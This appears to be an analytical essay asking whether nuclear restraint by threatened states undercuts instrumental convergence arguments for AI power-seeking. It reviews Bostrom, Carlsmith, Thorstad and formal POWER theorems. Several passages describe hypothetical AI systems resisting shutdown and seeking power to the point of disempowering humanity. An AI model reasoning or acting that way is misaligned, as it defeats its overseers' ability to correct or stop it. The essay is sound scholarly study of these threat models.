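# What nuclear restraint by threatened states implies for instrumental convergence arguments

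## The argument from nuclear restraint and the claims it is aimed at

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Many other states could have built the bomb and had reason to consider it. Carl Robichaud, a grantmaker in nuclear security, writes in the magazine Asterisk that about two dozen countries keep some ability to build one as a hedge. Sweden, Canada and Australia were among the states that seriously considered or pursued the bomb early on, and Sweden lay just across the Baltic from the Soviet Union. None of the three has the bomb today, and far fewer states have it than most forecasters of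 the 1950s and early 1960s expected.

This record seems to conflict with instrumental convergence, a thesis from the study of artificial intelligence. The thesis is that some means, such as survival, resources and power, serve almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will seek them. It underlies one leading argument that capable AI systems would be dangerous, which is that more power would help such a system reach its goal, whatever the goal was, and humans might be in the way. States also have very different goals, but nearly all of them want to survive, and many have had enemies who threatened their survival. Nuclear weapons are about the most concentrated form of power a state can own. If agents of every kind seek power, we need to explain why some states went without nuclear weapons.

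The argument from restraint compares AI agents to states, as the parties that decide whether to seek power. The bomb corresponds to whatever an AI agent might seek, such as money, computing capacity, or control over its own off switch. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of this sort at length. A more familiar comparison is between AI and nuclear technology, and it asks what controlling one can teach about controlling the other. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that make this second comparison, on subjects ranging from Cold War strategy to domestic safety rules. Robichaud's essay in Asterisk makes it too, drawing lessons for AI about norms, choke points in supply, and regulations that start weak and grow stronger.

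### Building the bomb and going without it

A nuclear weapons programme is a state's organised effort to produce a usable bomb. The hardest part is getting the highly enriched uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, which makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium, to the much higher level a weapon requires. Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Both techniques have civilian uses, so a state can come close to a bomb without announcing that it wants one, and perhaps without having decided to build one. A state that could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but has not done so is said to have nuclear latency.

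The main legal barrier is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. States that had already tested a weapon promised not to share the technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised not to acquire weapons and accepted safeguards, or inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, in return for cooperation on civilian nuclear technology. Robichaud writes in Asterisk that the treaty has 191 signatories but lets members run their own enrichment and reprocessing plants for peaceful purposes, so a state can follow every rule and still be "a screw's turn" from a weapon.

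Other states can also change how much a state gains from having the bomb. A security guarantee is a stronger state's promise to defend a weaker one, possibly with its own nuclear weapons. The United States gave such promises to allies in Europe and Asia, and in return the allies gave up nuclear ambitions of their own. A preventive attack is a strike meant to stop a state from acquiring a capability. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007 for that reason.

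A state shows nuclear restraint if it never starts a weapons programme, ends one before it yields a weapon, or gives up weapons it already holds, as South Africa did when it dismantled its six warheads.

### Omohundro's and Bostrom's versions

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the AI argument its early form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain drives, meaning tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". The usual example is a robot built to play chess, which it can't do once someone has switched it off. Being switched off is therefore a very bad outcome by the robot's own standard, and it will act to prevent this even if nobody has given it a wish to live. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro extended the reasoning to space, time, free energy and matter, because having more of these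 helps with almost any goal. The argument applies so widely because it doesn't depend on what the goal is or on whether the system is a neural network or a theorem prover.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later reduced the argument to a conditional: if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play when you are turned off, you should try not to be turned off. This gives an agent with one goal a reason to avoid being turned off. Predicting that the agent will act on that reason requires the further assumption that it has no stronger reason not to.

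The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence thesis its name and standard wording. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) distinguished final goals, which an agent values for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it values for what they lead to. The thesis is that several instrumental goals "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. The list does not include power as such. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) points out that power plays little explicit part in either Omohundro's or Bostrom's work, and that later writers introduced it as a heading that covers most of the items.

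Bostrom hedged the thesis more than its reputation suggests, and some of the hedges are also relevant to nuclear policy. Technology has costs as well as benefits, and whether an agent has reason to want a given technology depends on its situation and its final values. Even a "singleton", Bostrom's term for an agent with no serious rivals, might decline to develop a technology because it foresees no use for it, finds it too expensive, has a final value that forbids it, or is bound by an earlier commitment. A world government unsure of its own stability might avoid technologies that made weapons of mass destruction easy to produce, in case it one day collapsed. Every state that has considered the bomb has had rivals, and Bostrom allowed that when agents face rivals of similar power, strategic considerations complicate their reasons in ways not yet fully understood, and that these complications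 might amount to important qualifications.

### Usefulness, pursuit and catastrophic pursuit

Bostrom's statement runs from what would help an agent to what agents will probably do, and treats the second as following from the first. The philosopher David Thorstad separates them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds two claims in Bostrom's sentence and adds a stronger one that the case for catastrophe needs. Applied to power, they are:

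- The usefulness claim: power would help an agent reach its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- The pursuit claim: a wide range of capable agents are likely in fact to seek power.
- The catastrophic pursuit claim: such agents are likely to seek power to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

(Thorstad's own labels are Goal Realization, Goal Pursuit and Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.)

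An agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but that does not mean Thorstad would rob a bank tomorrow, even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Agents have several goals, and they will not always sacrifice the rest to advance one. It is even harder to infer that an agent will pursue something to a catastrophic degree. Most people want to be paid, few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone sets out to control the world. Fear of failure explains part of that, but Thorstad thinks most people would also find world domination unappealing even if it were offered to them.

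The inference can also fail for reasons unrelated to scruples. Gallow observes in *Instrumental Convergence?* that being a billionaire would probably help Gallow's ends, yet Gallow is not at all likely to try to become one. The time it would take is worth more to Gallow than the money, and the attempt would probably fail. Even if something would be good to have, whether it is rational to pursue it also depends on the sacrifices involved, the odds of success, the consequences of failure and the alternatives.

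So an agent may leave useful power alone because something else it values rules out the means, or because the power isn't worth what it would take to get it. This difference matters in the nuclear case because a government that finds the bomb repugnant and one that expects an air strike on its reactor may both end up without the bomb, but only the first resembles Thorstad in the bank example.

Gallow also warns that some definitions of power make the claim that it is useful trivially true. If power means the ability to pursue your ends effectively with no drawbacks, it is useful by definition, in the sense in which birthday candles with no drawbacks are useful. If power means having more options, the claim has content but may be false, since more options take longer to consider and may make others resentful. Formal work on power-seeking has had to choose among such definitions.

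### Where the claims enter the case for catastrophe

The best-known careful statement of the danger is a report that Joe Carlsmith wrote for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives six premises about what will be the case by 2070, each conditional on the ones before it. With the short labels that Thorstad attaches to them, they are roughly these:

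- Possibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks which bring real power (research, engineering, persuasion, political or military strategy), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power would do for those plans.
- Incentives: people have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
- Alignment difficulty: systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would seek it but still look attractive to deploy.
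- Power-seeking: some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and with high impact, on the order of a trillion dollars of damage taken together.
- Disempowerment: this power-seeking grows, in aggregate, into the permanent disempowerment of more or less all of humanity.
- Catastrophe: that disempowerment destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the probability of all six at about 5 per cent in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10 per cent in May 2022.

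Instrumental convergence enters in the middle of this chain. The usefulness claim supports alignment difficulty, because if power helps with nearly every goal, it is hard to find a goal worth giving a system that power would not help it achieve. The power-seeking premise requires the pursuit claim, since it concerns what systems will do. Disempowerment, on Thorstad's reading, requires the catastrophic pursuit claim. That reading is open to some doubt, because Carlsmith's premise is about the combined effect of many systems. Many agents might each take a moderate amount of power and together leave humans with none, even though none of them aimed to take all of it.

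According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, a companion to instrumental convergence, how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit on what its final goals might be. If so, great intelligence would not guarantee that a system cares about human welfare or dislikes taking power, and its designers would have to instill those attitudes.

Thorstad asks how badly alignment must fail for the argument to succeed. A system that values people drinking green tea slightly too much is misaligned, because its goals are not quite the ones people would want it to have, but it threatens nobody. Catastrophic pursuit requires a much worse failure. The system might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or it might value some other goal so highly that achievable amounts of it outweigh that harm. Thorstad accepts that training will produce some misalignment and that some of it will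 go undetected, but finds no good argument that it will be severe enough in either way.

Carlsmith's formulation of instrumental convergence is narrower than Bostrom's. It predicts that advanced systems already planning in pursuit of objectives their designers did not intend will, in general and by default, seek power in unintended ways under at least some circumstances. Carlsmith calls this an empirical claim and grants that exceptions are possible in principle, so evidence from other planning agents is relevant. Carlsmith considers humans, who plan and know what power is good for, though many of them do not seem especially hungry for it. Carlsmith replies that power-seeking depends on an agent's capabilities, objectives and circumstances together. Most people are about as capable as their neighbours, live under laws and have moral limits. They would cross the street to pick up a cheque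 for a billion dollars, but for them founding a billion-dollar company would not be worth the effort.

### The argument

States look like a harder case for Carlsmith than individuals do. No police force stands over them. A threatened state has its survival at stake, where the person who declines to found a company gives up only some money. And while the bomb was never a cheque lying in the street, it was not out of reach for a rich industrial country either, given that North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa, which Robichaud in Asterisk calls countries of modest means, all managed to build it. The argument from restraint can therefore be put like this:

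1. If the pursuit claim is true, capable goal-directed agents that would gain from a major form of power usually seek it.
2. States are capable goal-directed agents.
3. Nuclear weapons are a major form of power, and threatened states would gain from having them.
4. Many threatened states that were able to build nuclear weapons did not build them, or gave them up.
5. So the pursuit claim is false, or it holds only under conditions that its defenders need to state.

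The pursuit claim is about what is likely, so a few exceptions cannot refute it. "Many" in premise 4 must mean a large enough share of threatened, able states to conflict with "usually" in premise 1. Suppose forty states were threatened and able to build the bomb, and thirty-five built it. The five that abstained would not undermine the pursuit claim. The share that abstained depends on which states one counts as threatened and which as able.

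Premise 1 also ties the pursuit claim to one form of power, and a defender can object to that. Bostrom held that we can predict that an agent will pursue the instrumental goal, but not the specific actions it will take to get there. A state that declines the bomb in exchange for an American guarantee has arguably pursued security by an easier route, and so has a state that stops at latency. The objection is fair, but if signing a treaty, building a bomb and dismantling a bomb can all count as ways of seeking power, the pursuit claim no longer predicts anything about a state's behaviour, and it would be no better at predicting an AI system's. A defender who wants to use it as a forecast has to say in advance which substitutes count.

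Premise 2 raises an old dispute over whether a state has goals at all, or only contains people and offices that have them. Even those who grant that states are agents may doubt that they are the right kind. Carlsmith classifies nations and corporations as "human" because they consist centrally of human agents, and on that view the restraint of states is further evidence about humans.

What a state's restraint implies for the pursuit claim depends mostly on whether premise 3 is true of that state. Suppose a state went without the bomb because the attempt would have left it worse off, all things considered: an enemy would have struck first, or an ally would have abandoned it. Then premise 3 is false of that state, and an agent that reasons well about means and ends would be expected to show the same restraint. As in Gallow's case of the billionaire, this restraint reveals a condition on the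 pursuit claim. Suppose instead that the bomb would have made the state safer, but its leaders refused it because they thought such a weapon wrong or unworthy of the country they wanted. Then a capable agent turned down useful power because of its other goals, and many such cases would cast serious doubt on the pursuit claim as a generalisation about agents. Both states appear in the record as countries without nuclear weapons, so one has to know why they abstained to tell them apart.

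Of the three claims, the record can bear directly only on the pursuit claim, because that claim is about what agents do and the record shows what some agents did. The record bears on the usefulness claim only indirectly. A state's abstention does not show that the bomb would have been useless to it, just as Thorstad's honesty does not show that money is useless. But evidence that nuclear weapons bring states little influence or safety would count against calling them useful power.

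The catastrophic pursuit claim depends on the pursuit claim, because an agent that seeks enough power to disempower humanity is seeking power. If capable agents seldom seek power at all, they seldom seek it on that scale. But if the pursuit claim holds under certain conditions, the catastrophic version may also hold under those conditions. Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence is a weak guide to behaviour in many ordinary choices, where one cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals, but a better guide when the agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Nuclear history provides little evidence about this extreme case, because after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, no state considering a first bomb of its own had a good chance of gaining that much power.

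## What the formal power-seeking results prove

Since the mid-2010s, several researchers have tried to replace Bostrom's informal argument with theorems. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021), which contains the best-known ones, defines power mathematically and proves that, in certain environments, keeping options open is optimal for most goals. Whether such a theorem applies to a government considering the bomb depends on what the theorem assumes about the agent's goals and options, and about other parties who might interfere.

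### A definition of power

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, the standard model of choice over time in reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards). A Markov decision process is like a board game for one player. It has a finite set of states, like positions on the board, and each state allows certain actions. An action moves the player to a new state, sometimes by chance, with odds that depend only on the current state and the action. Each state has a reward, which is a number. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy collects more reward in the long run. Later rewards are weighted by the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, so a player with γ close to 1 is very patient.

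The list of what every state pays is the reward function, and it represents the agent's goal. One can keep the board fixed and vary the goal. From a given state, an agent might do well under one reward function and badly under another, and the average over many reward functions is roughly what Turner and colleagues call POWER. (The capitals distinguish it from the ordinary word.) Their exact definition is:

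POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the total discounted reward an optimal policy collects starting from state s. R(s) is the reward of s, and E is the average over the possible reward functions. The definition subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that.

The fraction in front turns a total into a figure per step. A dead end that gives a reward of r at every step has a total of r/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Subtracting the first r leaves γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the fraction gives r. If every reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a dead end therefore has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to a neighbouring state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

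POWER is close to one ordinary meaning of power, the ability to achieve a range of goals, which money increases and imprisonment reduces. But POWER is an average over possible goals, so a state of the environment with high POWER can still be bad for an agent's particular goals.

### Two doors

There are infinitely many reward functions, so a theorem about "most" of them needs a definition of the word. Turner and colleagues take any reward function and list its permutations, which are all the ways of assigning the same rewards to the states. A claim holds for most reward functions if, in every such list, at least as many permutations favour it as go against it.

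Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to outcome A, and the second lets the agent choose between outcomes B and C. There is no discounting, so only the final outcome matters. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways. A gets the 10 in two of them, which makes the first door best. In the other four, B or C gets the 10. So the second door is best for two thirds of the assignments, although nothing about A makes it worse than B or C. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the same arithmetic to explain why most goals would have the video-game character Pac-Man avoid a ghost. Being eaten is one outcome, while reaching a cherry and reaching an apple are two.

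The proof of the general theorems relies on swapping. Whenever an assignment of rewards favours the first door, one can exchange the reward of A with that of B, and the new assignment favours the second door. Different assignments give different results when swapped, so the assignments that favour the second door can never be outnumbered. Two theorems follow from this idea:

- States with more options have more POWER. If everything the agent can do from one state has a counterpart in what it can do from another, after a relabelling of states, then the second state has at least as much POWER for most reward functions.
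- Keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose two actions lead into regions that the agent can enter only by taking one of them, and the first region contains a relabelled copy of the second. Then, for most reward functions, the first action is at least as likely to be optimal.

Both hold at every discount rate. In both, if the larger set has useful options to spare, the reverse claim fails.

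A further theorem shows that agents that care only about their average reward over an unlimited future tend to end up in larger sets of final states. Reinforcement learning models often represent shutdown as a state the agent cannot leave, which makes it one final state among many. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding shutdown, which is the formal counterpart of Omohundro's argument that a chess robot would resist being switched off.

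Turner and colleagues show with a counterexample that optimal agents do not seek POWER by definition, even though POWER measures the ability to get reward. In their example, an agent can go north, which leads to a POWER of 3/4, or north-east, which leads to a POWER of 2/3. Yet north is optimal with probability only 1/3, and north-east with probability 2/3.

A simple map with these numbers shows how that can happen. The agent can settle at any of three places, X, Y or Z. One road goes north to X, then on to Y and finally Z. Another goes north-east straight to Y. An agent at X can choose among all three places, and the best of three draws averages 3/4. An agent at Y can choose between two, and the better of them averages 2/3. But the agent wants to go north only if X is the best of the three, which happens one time in three. Otherwise its destination is Y or Z, and going through X would waste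 a step, which counts against the route even for a very patient agent. So an agent can have a good reason to pass up power even if nothing bad would come of having it, because it may be able to get what it wants more directly.

What the theorems imply about real agents depends on how one reads "most". Turner and colleagues give every permutation the same weight, but they note that some may be likelier in practice, since designers try to specify good reward functions. They also restrict the results to optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, and state that the results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner went much further and predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. That prediction needs assumptions that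 are not in the theorems, for instance that a takeover is among the agent's options and would leave its other options intact.

### Agents that are not optimal

Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality. They consider any decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function, and call it retargetable if changing the setting can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose that every setting that leads away from power has n permuted versions that lead towards it, and that no two of these versions are the same, even across different settings. Then, in every family of settings that are permutations of one another, those that lead towards power outnumber the others by at least n to one. If the second door leads to n outcomes and the first to only one, at least n/(n + 1) of the assignments in which the rewards all differ favour the second door.

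A procedure that picks an outcome at random trivially satisfies the retargetability condition, but one that always picks the same option, whatever its setting, does not. The theorem therefore does not imply that such a fixed procedure tends towards power. This exception could matter for states, because a government that would refuse the bomb under any foreign policy it might adopt is not retargetable on that question, however many things the bomb would help it do.

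The result also depends on whether the agent values actions or final outcomes. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts with five possible actions, including climbing down a ladder. Suppose the player dies unless it climbs down. If the agent values actions for their own sake, then under most settings it will prefer one of the other four and die. If it values final outcomes, it will climb down under most settings, because far more outcomes can be reached that way. Turner and Tadepalli regard tendencies that come from valuing actions as less worrying, though also less useful in a machine. Counting alone cannot establish whether a given agent values actions or outcomes.

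They also argue that better learning algorithms are more retargetable. DQN, an older algorithm, never learns to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so no choice of reward can make it go elsewhere. Go-Explore, a more capable one, explores much more of the game and can be steered to many more outcomes. They infer that present systems may fail to resist shutdown merely because they plan too poorly, and that training more capable systems will, for most reward functions, produce agents that seek power. They label the last steps of this argument speculation. Those steps assume that different rewards in training produce agents with correspondingly different internal goals.

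Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the approach to trained agents in 2023, in work that Thorstad lists among the descendants of Turner's model. An earlier theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares uses a different model. In Tarsney's description, the agent distributes resources among separate regions of its environment, and fixed rules determine how each region changes and what new resources the agent gets at the next step. Tarsney objects that all these results assume a particular kind of goal, typically a discounted sum of rewards that the agent maximises or that its training rewarded, and that they assume a good deal about the situations the agent will face. Bostrom's thesis was supposed to cover a wide range of goals and situations.

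### Predicting an agent whose goals are unknown

Tarsney looked for something more general, using a model in which an agent moves through a decision tree. The tree branches at the agent's choices and at chance events, and each path ends in a final outcome. Each plan for getting through the tree gives a lottery, meaning a probability for every outcome. The agent has a utility for each outcome and picks the plan with the highest expected utility. We know only three things about its goals: no outcome is more likely than another to be the one it values, no pattern of utilities is ruled out, and it is not indifferent between all outcomes.

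Power in this model is the ability to bring about a wider range of lotteries. Suppose one branch offers every lottery that a second branch offers, plus others. An agent with random goals is more likely to take the first branch, because it can't do worse there and does better under some goals. If the extra lotteries extend the range in every direction, as more money might, the agent is practically certain to take the larger branch and will accept a small risk of a bad outcome to get it. Relabelling outcomes gives more ways to compare branches, but the conclusions are somewhat weaker.

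For example, a destroyed agent is left with a single lottery over what happens without it. If the agent could produce the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, then surviving gives it at least as many options as being destroyed.

Real choices seldom have this form, since each option usually rules out something that another would have allowed. Tarsney proves that giving every situation a power score can't solve this, because no scoring makes an agent with unknown goals always likelier to choose the higher score. With four outcomes, the proof goes as follows.

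One branch lets the agent rule out any one outcome, after which each of the remaining three has a probability of 1/3. The other branch lets it favour one outcome, which then has a probability of 1/2, while the other three get 1/6 each. An agent that is content with everything except one disaster gives the disaster a utility of 0 and everything else a utility of 1. It takes the first branch, where it can rule out the disaster and expect 1, because on the second the disaster has a probability of at least 1/6 and the agent can expect at most 5/6. An agent that cares about just one good outcome takes the second branch, where that outcome can have a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Both agents fit our few assumptions about goals, so we can't say which branch gives more power without knowing which sort of agent we are likely to meet. A state that could live with almost any future except conquest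 is like the first agent, and a state bent on recovering a lost province is like the second, so the two would want different kinds of military power.

The difficulty shrinks as the available power gets closer to absolute. An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome for certain, so every lottery is available to it, and no agent of the kind Tarsney describes could do better in any other position. Expected utilities change only gradually as the set of lotteries changes, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Even then, an agent may not seek it if it already expects to do very well, or if the attempt would greatly set back its goals.

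Gallow also assumes random goals but gets results that at first look quite different. Gallow's agent can care about any feature of the whole history of the world, including which choice it made, and how much it wants one history is independent of how much it wants another. Under these assumptions, for any two acts, a randomly drawn set of desires is as likely to favour the first as the second, so collecting resources has no advantage over dancing.

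With three or more acts to choose from, some biases appear. The agent leans towards acts that leave less to chance, because an act with many possible results mixes good and bad ones, so its expected value is usually middling and rarely the highest. Gallow proves this under the further assumption that desires follow a normal distribution. The bias does not rule out any act, and with three available, each still has at least a 25 per cent chance of being chosen. The agent also leans towards keeping its present desires, since a later self with other desires would choose less well by its present standards, and towards choices that allow more choices later.

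An option that leaves an agent more later choices can also be the more dangerous one. Gallow imagines an agent that can either stay safe, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Most of the available plans begin with roulette, so an agent with random desires that chooses a plan and sticks to it will probably play.

A reader of Gallow's draft objected that the even odds apply to pairs of complete plans, whereas instrumental convergence is about first steps. The example of the two doors shows that the reader is right. Any one of the three plans (A, B and C) is as likely to beat any other, but two of them begin with the second door, so the agent is twice as likely to go through it. Earlier in the exchange, Gallow had noted a bias towards first steps that open up more plans, and also a bias in the other direction, because plans for gaining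 power are somewhat less predictable. Gallow did not know which bias would be stronger in the reader's example. This second bias is hard to ignore in nuclear politics, because the result of a weapons programme depends heavily on how other states react.

### Several agents

None of these models includes a rival that reasons about what to do. A Markov decision process can include other parties, but only as part of the environment, like the ghosts in Pac-Man, which follow fixed rules, unlike a state's neighbours. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that they did not yet understand formally when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

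Stavrianos, whose project Alexander Turner supervised, extended the definition to games with several players. A player's POWER is the highest reward it could expect while the other players' strategies stay fixed, averaged over the goals it might have. The theorem covers constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total c. In these games, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

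In matching pennies, for example, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins 1 if the coins match and the second wins 1 if they differ, so the rewards always total 1. Suppose both players show heads every time. The first can win by carrying on, and the second could win by switching to tails, so each has a POWER of 1 and together they have 2. If both instead toss a fair coin, neither can average more than 1/2 by changing strategy, so their POWER totals 1. The extra 1 in the first case comes from the second player's mistake of always showing heads. Among players who make no such mistakes, one can have more POWER only if the others have less.

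The result supports the intuition that capable agents with opposed goals will compete for power, but it has little direct application to nuclear weapons. States are not in a constant-sum game, because a nuclear war would leave both sides worse off. A follow-up article, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, reports only a partial result for players who share all their rewards, and hypothesizes that power becomes scarcer as goals diverge. Tarsney gives an example with no conflict, in which several people ordering a pizza all like the same toppings and each would give way to any of the others. Each has absolute power over the order, and no one's power reduces anyone else's.

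Stavrianos's definition also measures how well one player could do if the other players' strategies stayed fixed. But a state deciding whether to start a weapons programme wants to know how its rivals will respond once they find out.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad makes three objections to using Turner and colleagues' theorems as evidence that AI will disempower humanity. The first, premise shifting, is that the case for catastrophe needs the catastrophic pursuit claim, but the theorems support a different one. They most directly support the claim that agents tend to avoid being shut down, which would explain why an agent already trying to take over would be hard to stop, but not why it would want to take over. POWER is a good position from which to achieve goals, and an agent that wanted to save the whales would also seek such a position.

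The best reply is that keeping options open may require resources, which run short when several agents want them for different things. Turner and colleagues conjecture as much, and Stavrianos's theorem shows one setting in which power is scarce. This would extend the argument from avoiding shutdown to ordinary competition, but not to the catastrophic pursuit claim, which would also require showing that disempowering people preserves more options than it destroys. Gallow doubts this because a future without people to deal with might contain fewer choices.

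The second objection uses what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that replaces the single state representing shutdown. The agent can move about freely in Dreamland, perhaps counting sheep, but can never leave. If the network is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going in. Anyone who accepts this has an easy remedy for the danger, which is to offer every agent a Dreamland. One could reply that an intelligent agent would regard all those states as much the same, and no better than being shut down, but that reply gives up the method of counting states.

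A defender can answer that we should count only the differences that are likely to matter to the agent's goals. Turner and Tadepalli do something like this in part of their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, where the reward depends on which items the player is carrying rather than on every detail of the screen. If counting sheep makes no difference to anything the agent values, then a million Dreamland states count as one. This seems right, but it means we have to know roughly what the agent's goals are about before we can count its options, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed to need no such knowledge.

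The last objection is that permutations are motivationally inert, meaning that they have no influence on what an agent does. Suppose an agent values being shut down above everything else. Most permutations of its values would make it avoid shutdown, but it acts on the values it has. The permutations could matter only if the agent might easily have ended up with those values instead. Thorstad gives the example of someone deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to the options means that far more permutations of this person's values favour a crime, but it doesn't put the old lady in any more danger.

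In reply, one can apply the permutations to the training process. Turner and Tadepalli hold that different reward settings would have produced agents with different goals. If designers can't tell which goals they are producing, treating all the permutations alike may be a fair way to represent their ignorance. Tarsney adds that, for someone who knows nothing about an agent's basic preferences, a dislike of seeking power is no more likely than a taste for it. But Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real AI systems will resemble a random draw, and designers do know something about those goals. In a note on a later copy of Stavrianos's article, Turner also rejected the idea that reward gives a trained system an incentive. In his view, reward shapes the system during training, but the system need not end up wanting reward. That makes it harder to infer counts of trained agents' goals from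 counts of reward functions.

The force of the inertness objection for AI therefore depends on how much training reveals about a system's goals or controls them. The objection is close to decisive for states, because we know a lot about what governments want and don't have to treat Sweden's aims in 1960 as a random draw from every aim a country might have. This knowledge doesn't always lead us to predict restraint. If we know that a state wants above all to survive and that the bomb would help it survive, we can predict without any theorem that it will want the bomb.

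### The conditions, and the choice to build a bomb

The theorems about single agents rest on conditions that a decision about nuclear weapons may not meet.

| Condition | Where the results use it | In the choice to build a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Nested option sets | Turner and colleagues need the larger set of options to contain a relabelled copy of the smaller. Tarsney needs the same of the available lotteries. | Holds only if building rules out nothing the state could have had without building. |
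| Goals drawn symmetrically | Turner and colleagues give equal weight to every permutation of rewards. Tarsney treats every permutation of utilities as equally likely. | Fails, because nearly all states want to survive and hardly any would like to be attacked. |
| No opponents who respond | The single-agent models treat other parties as fixed rules of the environment. | Fails if a rival decides what to do after it learns of the programme. |

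A small decision tree in Tarsney's style shows how the first condition can fail. It has three possible outcomes: the state ends up armed, it ends up unarmed and at peace, or it suffers a preventive attack that wrecks its programme. If the state does not build, it is certain to be unarmed and at peace. If it builds and nobody interferes, it can keep the weapons or dismantle them, and we assume for now that dismantling has no drawbacks. Building then offers the same outcome as not building, plus one more, so the option sets are nested and the theorem applies. A state with random goals is more likely to build than not.

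Now suppose that a rival attacks with probability p whenever the state starts building. Only a state that doesn't build can now be certain of staying unarmed and at peace, and only a state that builds can become armed, so neither set of options contains the other. Relabelling the outcomes does not help, because a certain outcome stays certain under any labels and building no longer offers one. The theorem therefore does not apply to this choice.

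We can still work out what a particular state should do. Suppose it values being armed at 1, being unarmed and at peace at 0.8, and being attacked at 0. If p is the risk that building the bomb leads to an attack, building has an expected value of 1 − p, so the state should build only if that risk is below one in five. At a risk of one in four, it should not build, even though it would like to have the bomb. The usefulness claim can therefore be true of this state while the pursuit claim gives the wrong prediction.

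Building is still better in at least three of the six possible rankings of the three outcomes, whatever the risk. But two of the six put being attacked first, and another two put it second. Only two put it last, as almost any real government would. Of these, a state that prefers being unarmed should not build, and a state that prefers being armed should build only if the risk of attack is small enough. So if states rank being attacked last, not building is the better choice for at least half of the goals they might have, and for a larger share as the risk rises.

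## How many threatened states went without the bomb, and what predicts it

Scholars of international relations made an argument much like Bostrom's about states long before anyone applied one to AI. It belongs to realism, a school of thought that starts from the premise that no world government protects states from one another. John Mearsheimer set out a well-known version of the argument in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001). He assumes that no authority stands above the great powers, that each can hurt the others, that none can be sure what the others intend, that each wants above all to survive, and that each acts rationally. He concludes that the safest position is to be much stronger than everyone else, so great powers keep looking for chances to gain power at one another's expense. In his account, it makes little difference whether a country is a democracy or a dictatorship,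 much as it made no difference to Omohundro whether a system was a neural network or a theorem prover.

The realist argument relies on a narrower range of goals than Bostrom's, since it assumes only that states want to survive, as nearly all do. It also assumes a more dangerous environment, in which neighbours could attack. It therefore fits nuclear decisions better than the single-agent theorems, which include no such neighbours. Even so, realists disagree about how much power states will want. Kenneth Waltz started from similar premises in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) and concluded that states want enough power to be safe, since a state that seeks much more tends to frighten others into combining against it. Realists can therefore agree that states seek power while disagreeing about whether they seek dominance, and the pursuit claim differs from the catastrophic pursuit claim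 in a similar way.

In 1995 Bradley Thayer concluded that a security threat is both necessary and sufficient for a state to build nuclear weapons. Sufficiency means that every threatened state that can build the bomb does so. This is very close to premise 1 of the argument from restraint, applied to states, so a threatened state that could build the bomb but has not done so is evidence against both. Necessity matters less here. A state that built the bomb without facing a threat would refute it but would support instrumental convergence, because that state would have wanted power anyway.

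### The forecasts

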